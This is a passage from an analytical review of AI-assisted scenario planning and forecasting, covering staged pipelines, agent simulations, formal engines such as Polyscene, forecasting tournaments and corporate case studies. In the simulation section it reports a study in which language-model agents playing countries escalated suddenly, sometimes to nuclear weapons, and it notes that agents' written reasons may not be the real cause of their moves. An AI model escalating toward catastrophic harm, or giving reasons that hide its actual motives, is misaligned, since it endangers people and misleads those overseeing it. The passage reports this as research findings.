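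This method does not check whether the events in a story fit together or record where they came from. The OECD officials thought the results might be good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publications unless someone reviewed them thoroughly.

### Splitting the work into stages

A staged process produces output at each step that a planner can read and correct. For the shipping company worried about its port, the process might look like this.

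| Stage | What the model produces |
|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Notes on harvests, bread prices, unrest and strikes, with sources |
| Extract drivers | A short list, such as rainfall, grain imports and the army's loyalty |
| Combine them | Sets of values that could occur together, such as drought and low imports |
| Write | A story for each combination |
| Criticise | Objections, such as a coup that nothing earlier in the story explains |
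| Revise | Corrected stories |

If the port closes in the finished story, the planner can trace the closure to a driver, and the driver to a report. She can also fix a mistake in the list of drivers without starting again.

Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) built part of such a process for the American army, described in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*. Their scenarios are starting situations for exercises, not futures for strategists, but the division of labour would suit either. They broke the job into blocks, such as the backstory, the terrain and the forces on each side, and mapped how the blocks depend on one another. Then they decided how much to trust the model with each block. It writes some alone, drafts others for an expert to check, and only offers options for those that need creative judgement. One model coordinates the work by querying several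 helpers, each of which draws only on its own documents.

The handovers between stages caused problems. When the researchers described maps in words, the models confused directions and misread the layout, so the helper now draws simplified maps showing only what the coordinator has requested. Hans and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may do better. But any staged process can pass a mistake forward. If the shipping company's model omits the dockworkers' union when it extracts drivers, every later stage will probably omit it too, and a critic built on the same model could easily fail to catch the omission.

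### Models that play governments and firms

A simulation is like a war game with language models as the players. The designer gives each model a role, a starting situation and usually a list of permitted moves. In every round, each model reads what the others have done and chooses what to do next. A person or another model can then write up the log of moves as a scenario. The moves can form a chain of events that the designer didn't foresee.

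*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which eight agents played countries in a 14-day crisis. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation, and the agents chose among 27 moves, from negotiating to starting a war. All five language models the researchers tried were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Current models may behave differently, but their results would still be hard to interpret. If 60 of 100 simulated crises end with a port closed, that doesn't make a closure 60% likely, because the agents may be more aggressive or more cautious than the people they stand for.

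The choice of model could also change the result. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites research that found systematic geopolitical biases in how models describe international tensions, and these biases differed between models and between languages. A company that runs its simulation on one model in one language therefore can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and language it chose.

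Older simulations use agents that follow written rules. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) compares these with agents powered by language models. It reviews 22 studies, most of them from 2024, and nearly all used language models to build the simulation, mainly to power the agents. Language-model agents suit loosely defined situations and may pick up unspoken social norms that are hard to write as rules. But they lack consistent goals, and the reasons for their actions are difficult to find out. According to the review, they will probably do worst in unusual settings that their training data doesn't cover. This is a serious drawback for scenarios, which are supposed to include unfamiliar situations.

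Researchers can read the private reasoning an agent writes before it moves. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) analyses this reasoning to see, for instance, whether an agent attacked because it feared being attacked first. The paper doesn't claim that the agents behave as real leaders or states do. An agent's written reason may also not be the real cause of its move, so the log of a game is better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

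Replaying history is a poor way to test a simulation, because the models have been trained on accounts of what happened. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a 2024 system whose agents replayed the two world wars. The training data for a model playing Germany in 1914 includes many accounts of how the war began. Researchers call this problem temporal leakage. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a study of simulated firms across fifty years of technological change, discusses it.

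### How a formal engine works

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios without a language model. An analyst lists the facts that matter and the events that can change them, and the program finds every ending those events can lead to. The paper's example is a much simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the Shell example, the state consists of six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the oil producers' cartel is united and whether the region is at war, plus the importing country's ability to buy oil, which can be low, normal or high. In 1972 the cartel is united, the region is at peace, and the importing country's ability to buy oil is normal. Five actions can change the state.

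| Action | When it can happen | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| War breaks out | From the start | The region is at war |
| The importer resupplies its ally | After war breaks out | The ally has new supplies |
| The cartel imposes an embargo | After the resupply | The importer is less able to buy oil |
| The cartel splits | From the start | The cartel is no longer united |
| The importer's economy grows | After the split | The importer is better able to buy oil |

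The budget is the largest number of events a scenario may contain. With a budget of three, the actions allow 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens.

Constraints then remove the sequences that would make poor scenarios. An embargo can't continue after the cartel splits. When a country or the cartel acts, the action must serve the actor's own aims, respond to another's action, or prepare for a later action that does either. A war or a split must have consequences. The importer's ability to buy oil must have changed by the end, because that is what Shell cares about, and the ending must differ from the united cartel and peaceful region that Shell expected.

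Ten of the 14 sequences fail because a war or a split leads to nothing. The sequence where nothing happens and the one where a war leads only to the resupply also fail, because neither changes the importer's ability to buy oil. Two scenarios remain. In one, war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

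The drivers in this example are the unity of the cartel and war in the region. Polyscene gives one scenario for each combination of their values that it can reach within its event budget. A divided cartel in a region at war takes four events, so it is missing from this set but would appear with a budget of four.

Abdelwahed and colleagues say they based these events on what happened in 1973. Polyscene finds an embargo because they included one, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

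### Polyscene's run as of January 2021

The researchers also backtested their method, running it as of a past date and comparing its output with what followed. They chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and the drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. The 65 permitted actions came from a standard scheme for classifying news events. A script worked out the countries' relations on 1 January 2021 from a week of news reports and from tables of borders, alliances and sanctions.

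With a limit of five events, Polyscene produced eight scenarios in about eight seconds. Five pairs were at war in at least one scenario.

| Pair | Relations at the start | War by January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Hostile | Yes, from April 2024 |
| Iran and the United States | Hostile | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Iran and Ukraine | Hostile | No |
| Russia and Ukraine | Tense | Yes, from February 2022 |
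| Russia and the United States | Tense | No |

These were the only three wars among the six countries in those five years, so the set had full coverage. Coverage is the share of later events that appear in at least one scenario in the set.

Luck is an unlikely explanation if every pair was equally likely to fight. There are 3,003 ways to choose five pairs from 15, and 66 of them include all three pairs that went to war, since the other two can be any of the remaining 12. Five pairs drawn at random would therefore include all three wars about 2% of the time.

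But in 2021, a war between Israel and Iran already seemed more likely than one between Israel and Ukraine. Seven pairs of countries started out hostile or tense: the five in the table, Russia and Israel, and China and the United States. All three wars were between pairs in this group. There are 21 ways to choose five pairs from those seven, and six of them include all three wars, so the chance of a random choice including all three rises to 29%. A planner with no engine could also have listed all seven pairs and caught every war, with four false alarms compared with Polyscene's two.

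Hindsight could also make the result look better than it should. The researchers chose the six countries in 2026, when five of them had already fought in at least one of the wars the researchers were looking for. They sensibly used news from 2020 to set the cut-offs for "tense" and "hostile", but they wrote the rules knowing what had happened. They also counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. These choices don't imply bad faith, and the researchers present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. A better test would be to publish a set of scenarios for the next five years and later compare it with what happened.

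The routes to these wars were less accurate than the endings. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, although Iran is hostile to Ukraine at the start. Many routes can lead to the same ending, and Polyscene shows the first one it finds. No scenario in the set had Russia fighting Ukraine while Iran fought Israel or the United States, as happened in 2024 and 2025. With a budget of seven, however, one scenario combined a war between Russia and Ukraine with one between Iran and the United States.

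### What it missed in shipping

The second backtest covered how disruption on four shipping routes could affect a manufacturer that depended on them. The drivers were whether the route was closed, whether shipping lines had diverted their ships, and whether the manufacturer had stopped a production line. The researchers took the permitted actions from work published before 2021, which reduces hindsight bias.

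Each route's set contained three endings. In one for the Suez Canal, shipping lines had diverted while the canal was open, which happened from December 2023. In the scenario they diverted because of a blockage that the authorities later cleared, but the real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Another ending matched the week in March 2021 when the ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal, but the researchers didn't count it because they had used that week to set their thresholds.

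The Suez set included no factory stoppages, the outcome a manufacturer would care about most. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. In Polyscene's rules, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceeds the budget of five events. The researchers write that a larger budget could produce a stoppage, but the Suez set still had the same three endings with a budget of seven. A single long delay can stop a factory, but rules that count each late delivery as a separate event make a stoppage look far-fetched.

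For Panama, the engine correctly found that shipping lines might divert, but in its scenario the cause was a blockage and the ships went around South America. The actual cause was a drought that lowered the canal's water level, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The rules didn't include a railway, so the engine could not have found that outcome with any budget. Not counting the *Ever Given*, three of the twelve endings across the four routes came true, but none of the three for the Strait of Hormuz did.

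### Older engines, and a language model that feeds one

Cross-impact balance analysis, which dates from 2001, finds values of the drivers that can hold at the same time. Experts score how strongly each value of one driver promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives an example in which five people each agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion. Suppose Tom has no opinion, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Helen pushes Tom towards agreeing by 3 and Max pushes him away by 2, so agreeing scores +1, having no opinion 0 and disagreeing −1. The combination is inconsistent because Tom has no opinion when agreeing scores highest. Of the 243 possible combinations, only two are consistent for all five people.

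The result describes the end state but not how it comes about, whereas Polyscene gives a sequence of events. However, the scores can express weak and strong influences, which Polyscene's conditions can't.

IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor traces how current news could lead to consequences for a company. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which a risk expert and an assistant spent three months drawing maps of causes and effects. Experts rated how likely and how serious each effect was, and the program gave likelier and more serious links a lower score. It then found many of the paths from news to consequences with the lowest total scores, and grouped similar paths into three to six scenarios. Users considered a graph of the paths essential because it showed why they got a particular scenario. They reported that about 80% of the scenarios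 identified effects on their business, though nobody collected detailed feedback on each scenario.

In a second paper, *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor*, Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2021) replaced most of the map-drawing with an early language model that searched documents for answers to questions such as "What does X cause?" In a client's test, the program found 1,775 causal links in 293 documents within four hours, or about six per document, while experts found 34 links in 22 documents, or about one and a half per document. It is unclear from these figures whether the program was more thorough than the experts or less selective.

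IBM's method steers users towards the more likely and more serious paths. Polyscene doesn't account for likelihood, so an obscure ending has the same chance of appearing as a familiar one. This helps it produce surprising scenarios, but readers must decide which scenarios deserve attention.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) describes a newer system that uses a language model in place of experts. Gemini 3 Flash played five specialists discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 drivers with three possible values each, giving over 14 million combinations, and assigned a score and a confidence level to every influence between drivers. A cross-impact engine then ran 10,000 times with random disturbances, varying the scores more where the panel had been less confident. Ten simulated stakeholders,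 such as industry and labour unions, chose one of four candidate paths, and a final panel converted it into numbers for energy models.

Anyone can look up the reason for a particular score in the transcripts, but they run to more than 250,000 words and would take about 17 hours to read in full. One model wrote every part, so agreement among five specialists is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be. The researchers also told the stakeholders to prefer paths that reached net-zero emissions by 2050, and the panel chose one of those paths.

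Ross and Ross warn that a consistent combination can still make an incoherent story. Prose can also make a path look more coherent than it is. In the chosen path, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw, but in the narrative this coincides with "the final push towards net-zero", which a reader could easily mistake for the reason.

### Fluency, traceability, consistency and surprise

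The table compares the four methods on how well their scenarios read, how easily a planner can trace each step to its source, whether the events fit together, and how likely the scenarios are to contain something new to the planner.

| Method | Fluency | Traceability | Consistency | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | High | Poor | Unchecked | Often familiar ideas |
| Stages | High | Good if the planner keeps each stage's output | Depends on the critic | Limited by the evidence and drivers |
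| Simulation | The log needs rewriting | Moves are clear, motives aren't | Agents' aims may drift | Interaction can produce unplanned events |
| Formal engine | Bare lists of events or values | Each step follows from a written rule or score | Guaranteed, but only under those rules | New combinations of listed events |

A method that looks good in this table could still produce dull scenarios, so how readers rate machine-written scenarios against human-written ones is a separate question.

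A formal engine can produce combinations of events that nobody would think to write down, but it can't use an event that nobody has listed. A language model can help supply missing events because its training text describes far more of them than any analyst could list, though the model tends towards familiar stories. If an analyst asked it how cargo could cross Panama when the canal's water is low, its answer would probably include the railway. The analyst could then add the railway to the engine's rules and run the engine to find what else might follow.

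## Are AI-written scenarios as good as those people write?

A planner might judge AI-written scenarios by whether they read as well as a consultant's, whether they predict events better than her colleagues do, or whether managers make better decisions after using them. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the others.

### Can readers tell the difference?

Spaniol and Rowland, whose definition of a scenario many planners use, tried ChatGPT in early 2023. They checked its output against a list of what a text needs to count as a scenario, though a text can meet such a list without being useful. According to *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, Spaniol and Rowland concluded that such a tool could give practitioners a narrative to build on, as long as someone checked the text and nobody passed it off as their own work.

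*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) compared scenarios written by people with scenarios from three models that are now long out of date. The human scenarios were about a sentence long and came from 238 reports, mostly by public institutions. Each model wrote 1,080 more on the same subjects, such as education in Europe in 2040. Then 42 experts in foresight, AI and language processing judged a random sample of 20 sentences without knowing who had written them.

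By Kozachek's averages, the experts took the human sentences for human about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 58% for GPT-3 and 55% for GPT-3.5. Kozachek concludes that experts can't tell human and AI sentences apart, but if they had seen no difference, every source should have scored about the same. They may have noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps because they expected machines to write like official reports. With only 20 sentences, the gap could also be due to luck.

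A single sentence also has no room for a chain of events, which is most of what makes a scenario useful. When Kozachek asked GPT-3.5 about European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, it gave the same sentence about hydrogen all three times, and GPT-4 changed only some of the words. An expert who rates one sentence at a time can't notice the repetition. Today's models would probably not repeat themselves so crudely, but raters would still need to see the whole set of scenarios, because planners use them in sets.

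*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent comparison. It used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people start from one event, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same about each answer. The starting points were four AI products, ranging from chatbot companions already in wide use to a "death app" that exists only as a concept. AI agents did the exercise 30 times for each product. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople also did the exercise, and some of them could ask an AI for suggestions.

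The researchers then asked 170 specialists to rate 103 risks from the agents, and another 120 to rate 89 risks from the people. The agents' risks were more systemic, meaning the harm would spread widely through society. Experts came up with fewer risks, but the raters rated those risks as more likely. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns.

This is weaker evidence for the agents than it looks. Different specialists rated the two lists, and the researchers had kept only the systemic risks from the agents' output, which probably explains part of the difference. The human list also included ideas from people who had AI help. Seven senior figures who reviewed 85 of the agents' risks added 19 new ones, so the agents had missed some even after 30 attempts at each product. Risks that raters find more likely also may not be better, since people tend to find familiar ideas plausible.

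*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) reports ratings of AI-written scenarios about the risks of using AI agents at work. The researchers generated 8,356 scenarios. They had 45 workers each rate ten for their own occupation, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate all 8,356.

| Average rating out of 5 | Workers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Useful | 3.70 | 3.38 |
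| Original | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rare | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The workers found the scenarios believable but only moderately original. The model rated them as more plausible and much less original than the workers did. The workers didn't rate any human-written scenarios, so we can't tell whether the originality score of 2.96 is low by human standards. Human planners can be unoriginal too, as the 13 studies of Russia's future showed.

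Nobody seems to have published a study in which raters read complete scenario sets, some by experienced planners and some by a 2026 model, without knowing which was which. A planner choosing a tool today would want that comparison.

### Picking winners on Kickstarter

There is better evidence on whether models can predict events. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in autumn 2025 on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the outcomes were known, so no model could have been trained on the results.

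GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each of the 30 projects, leaving out the project's name and how much it had raised so far. Each model then compared every pair of projects in both orders, predicting which would raise more money. This made 870 comparisons per model, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. Each of 346 managers made three of these comparisons. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without AI or the internet.

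The main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is random. It equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank and n is the number of projects. The typical miss, which is the square root of the average d², can be calculated from the correlation. The last column shows how much money a judge's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

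| Judge | Rank correlation | Typical miss | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 places | 50% | 19% |

(Elsewhere the paper says that the best investor ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly.)

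The difference between Gemini and the managers is much too large to be luck. The difference between Gemini and the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063. Gemini's score probably owes something to luck, because it was the best of about twenty models, but the main GPT-5 models also did well, scoring between 0.67 and 0.71. The Claude models, though well known, ranked near the bottom. In a second contest with 26 new projects and no human judges, Gemini and the GPT-5 models again did well, though with lower scores.

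The managers did much better when measured by money raised than by ranking accuracy. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and most of the money went to a few of them, which the managers were good at spotting. Their mistakes were mostly in ranking the mediocre projects against each other. An investor backing only the top five would have done about as well following the managers as following a good model.

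Combining the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67. But the researchers only merged two finished rankings, and the investor never saw the model's reasoning or had a chance to challenge it.

The setting suited the models, which work well with short written summaries. A real investor would watch the video, try the product and question the founders. But the people and the models had the same information, and the models used it better.

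The models ranked 30 possibilities that the researchers supplied, which is still very different from imagining futures. The shipping company's planner has to think of a drought before anyone can judge how likely it is. Polyscene missed Panama's railway because nobody had put it on the list, and better ranking wouldn't have helped. The Kickstarter results also arrived within weeks and depended on thousands of members of the public, while a company's strategy may take years to show results and rivals will respond to it. Csaszar and colleagues mention both limits.

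### Models against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of events, and models have improved very quickly at them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models seemed to beat the human crowd but were well behind experts. The best systems are no longer well behind experts.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are forecasting programs built on language models. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

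| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is tiny, and luck could easily explain it. The best individuals may still have an edge, because four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In the summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, bots were in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August, before the contest had finished. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports those standings and withdraws an earlier view that models couldn't compete with the best people. (De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

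The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters led by 0.017 points on the Brier score early in 2026. (Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on this version of the measure.) Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July.

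But the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI with a two-year-old human record instead of with people forecasting now. Good Judgment owns the trademark "Superforecaster", so it has an interest in the answer, but this is a sound objection, which the institute also makes. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

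*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. By August 2026, neither AI systems nor superforecasters had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore reach the human level on these questions by staying close to the price, but the shipping company's planner will have no market price for a port closure in 2035.

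The Metaculus results support the same conclusion without depending on old human forecasts. They are also more trustworthy than earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters, most of which came from questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, warns that such tests are prone to temporal leakage, where a model draws on information from after the forecast date, and that telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work.

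The best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human teams on questions that resolve within months. This makes them useful for estimating the probability of a signpost, such as bread prices doubling by next summer. It doesn't show that they can forecast twenty years ahead or work out which signposts to ask about.

### What a chatbot does for the person using it

Having a good AI forecaster doesn't automatically make a manager forecast well. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment in the journal Strategy Science, tested this with 348 people who had made decisions about business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter startups, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the one they thought would do better. The startup that made a water-filter bottle succeeded, while the one that made a charging and storage unit for power sockets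 failed.

Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Some had three minutes to assess each startup, and the others had no time limit. The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs and market size, and counted how many categories each person covered.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, no time limit | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Categories covered, time limit | 3.2 | 4.2 |
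| Chose the right startup, no time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Chose the right startup, time limit | 54% | 65% |

People with the chatbot covered many more categories but didn't make significantly better choices. The increase in categories came partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers had told the chatbot to organise its answers by the same criteria they used for counting. People with the chatbot could also copy its points into their lists. They remembered fewer of the points they had written than people without the chatbot did, which suggests that a longer list didn't always mean more thought.

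The experiment didn't find that the chatbot helped people choose correctly, but it didn't rule out a large benefit. With the two time conditions combined, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without. A difference of this size could easily be luck, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18.

The experiment also tested only one pair of startups. If GPT-4o happened to produce more attractive arguments for the water bottle, its users would seem to have good judgment, even though the same tendency might have led them to the worse startup in another pair. Solving this would take many more pairs, as in Csaszar's contest, rather than more participants.

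The chatbot's side effects were clearer than its benefits. People who used it felt more overloaded with information and more pressed for time, even when they had no time limit. They also felt less ownership of their lists of pros and cons. A chatbot that answers with ten categories of advice gives its user more to read, which may be unwelcome when a manager has only an hour before a board meeting.

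*AI forecasting in 2026* describes an older trial with a better result. In that trial of 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The tasks differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why one assistant helped and the other made no clear difference. People may gain more from help estimating a probability than from a longer list of considerations.

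Neither experiment gave anyone a scenario, so there is no evidence either way on whether people decide better with AI-written scenarios than with human-written ones or with none.

### Faster scenarios in companies and governments

Organisations have adopted the tools without that evidence, mostly to save time. The World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that between 60% and 69% of them used AI for early research, such as summarising data and looking for signs of change. Many worried about the quality of its output and whether they could trust it.

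In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a quicker version of the Oxford approach. It starts with the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy takes for granted. Planners find it by interviewing managers or reading board papers, then pick a few of its assumptions and build scenarios that challenge them. People do most of the building, and a language model helps with the research and writes the drafts.

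Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, used the method in early 2025. Its strategy team chose 15 topics and asked a language model to find sources on each, which the team read for itself. At a one-day workshop, staff and outside experts received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would destroy jobs on a large scale. They arranged the cards into sequences of events leading to 2040. A model turned the results into stories about life in Britain, and the team used AI to make a three-minute video of each for the company's executives.

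Fazer, a Finnish food company, listed 15 assumptions and brought together 20 senior staff for two days to work on eight of them. One resulting scenario described what would happen if efforts against climate change failed and the crops Fazer depends on suffered. Managers had thought of climate change mainly in terms of cutting emissions, so the scenario shifted their attention to supplies. The benefit is believable, but it seems to have come from the discussion and research as much as from the model's prose.

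Ramirez and colleagues, who developed the method or work at the two companies, estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These figures don't include the interviews and workshops, which still took time. At Unum, AI also created some new work, because the team probably wouldn't have made videos without it.

The professional-looking videos of life in 2040 may also produce more narrative bias than a page of text would. Nobody tested for this by asking Unum's executives for probabilities before and after they watched. Ramirez and colleagues do say that the videos helped executives understand the scenarios quickly and reduced misinterpretation.

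An Australian state government reports larger savings from a pilot in which it used language models to generate scenarios. Picavet, Maroni and colleagues describe the pilot in *Human machine collaboration for strategy foresight*. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, an article from the research team's own university, QUT, claims the pilot cut costs by about 60% and staff hours by 60% to 70%. The pilot also produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

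If the 60% saving applies to the whole set, the cost of each scenario fell by 80%. But cost per scenario is a poor measure of success. Managers can't keep many more than four in mind, so the second four may add little and take more time to read. QUT presents the larger number as a gain in "diversity and depth", though eight scenarios can differ less from one another than four well-chosen ones. The claimed savings aren't evidence that the government made a better decision, and QUT has a reason to present its project favourably. Still, large savings are plausible, since much of the work was reading and sorting thousands of pages of policy documents.

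### Building scenarios or just reading them

Persson and colleagues studied whether people feel ownership of a scenario written by a chatbot. Ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, spent a day on the future of recycling. They split into two groups and first discussed a scenario the researchers had made in advance with ChatGPT 3.5, another outdated model. Each group then chose one direction for each of seven themes, such as whether energy would be cheap or expensive. A facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT while the managers listened to a presentation. The managers then discussed and revised the result.

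Six of the ten participants answered a survey some weeks later. Asked whether creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership over it, five chose 4 out of 5 and one, who remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios, chose 3. They rated ChatGPT's contribution slightly higher, at an average of 4.3, and the clarity of the method lower, at 3.5. No comparison group wrote scenarios without ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether the sense of ownership would have been stronger without it.

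Persson and colleagues also asked the six managers which of the four scenarios best captured the future. Three chose the one they had helped to create, which the researchers take as a sign that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it. But each manager had helped to create only one of the four, so if they had all chosen at random, we would expect only one or two to pick their own. With six people the difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the bias is absent.

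Managers may be more willing to act on a scenario they feel is theirs, and Wack warned that material its users hadn't absorbed would be "like water on a stone". But people also tend to overvalue what they have made, so a manager may defend her own scenario long after events have contradicted it.

If people benefit mainly from building scenarios, a tool that delivers finished ones could remove the useful part of the exercise. Wack's experience supports this, because he learned most from working out how the uncertainties interacted. In Borås, ChatGPT presented at least one trend as good that some managers had thought was bad, which started a discussion. A manager who only received the finished text might never have noticed that she disagreed with it.

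The controlled experiments don't show that building scenarios is better than reading them, however. Schoemaker's students gave wider ranges after reading a single scenario than after writing one, and Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after imagining Canada's breakup in detail. If building scenarios can mislead people, having AI write them might prevent some of the harm but also lose some of the benefit.

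The loss also depends on who would have written the scenarios. At Shell, a small team of planners wrote them and the directors mostly listened. Directors like these would lose little if AI wrote the scenarios equally well, because they would receive finished documents either way. The planners would lose more, and so would the company if it relies on them to understand the oil market. If a company replaces a week of workshops for its managers with eight AI-written stories sent by email, all the managers lose the discussion.

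Writing the prose is probably the safest part to hand over to AI. The Oxford method leaves the choice of assumptions and most of the argument about causes to people, who can spend the time they save on the decision itself. But at Unum, most of the people who arranged the cards were not the executives who approved the strategy. The executives saw the scenarios as finished videos, though they could have spent an hour or two with the cards first.

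## What goes wrong when scenarios are produced in bulk?

A planner who asks a language model for four scenarios about the port could almost as easily ask for a thousand. The larger set should be more likely to include what actually happens, but it may also repeat the same few stories, and its size may mislead readers about how likely each outcome is. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from other kinds of text, such as metaphors, quiz answers and political arguments, so applying it to scenarios takes some inference.

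### Many texts, few ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to measure similarity. Identical texts score 1, and texts on unrelated subjects score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

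In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The original study compared its pairs only with pairs of answers to different requests, which have a similarity score of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is smaller than the original comparison suggested but still present.

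Neither study measured how similar people's answers are. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 390 requests in 13 languages that several volunteers had already answered. They gave the same requests to 23 models that anyone can download.

| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
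| From different people | 0.657 |

Switching models therefore closes about half the gap between one model and a group of people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but the gap barely changed when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and measured overlapping strings of letters. The first row compares one model with several people, and a single planner who wrote 50 scenarios would repeat herself too. But the comparison fits the choice many companies face between a workshop of ten people and one model asked many times.

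Better prompts can increase diversity, but it is less clear that they produce new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became more varied by most measures, and under the best rewordings the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

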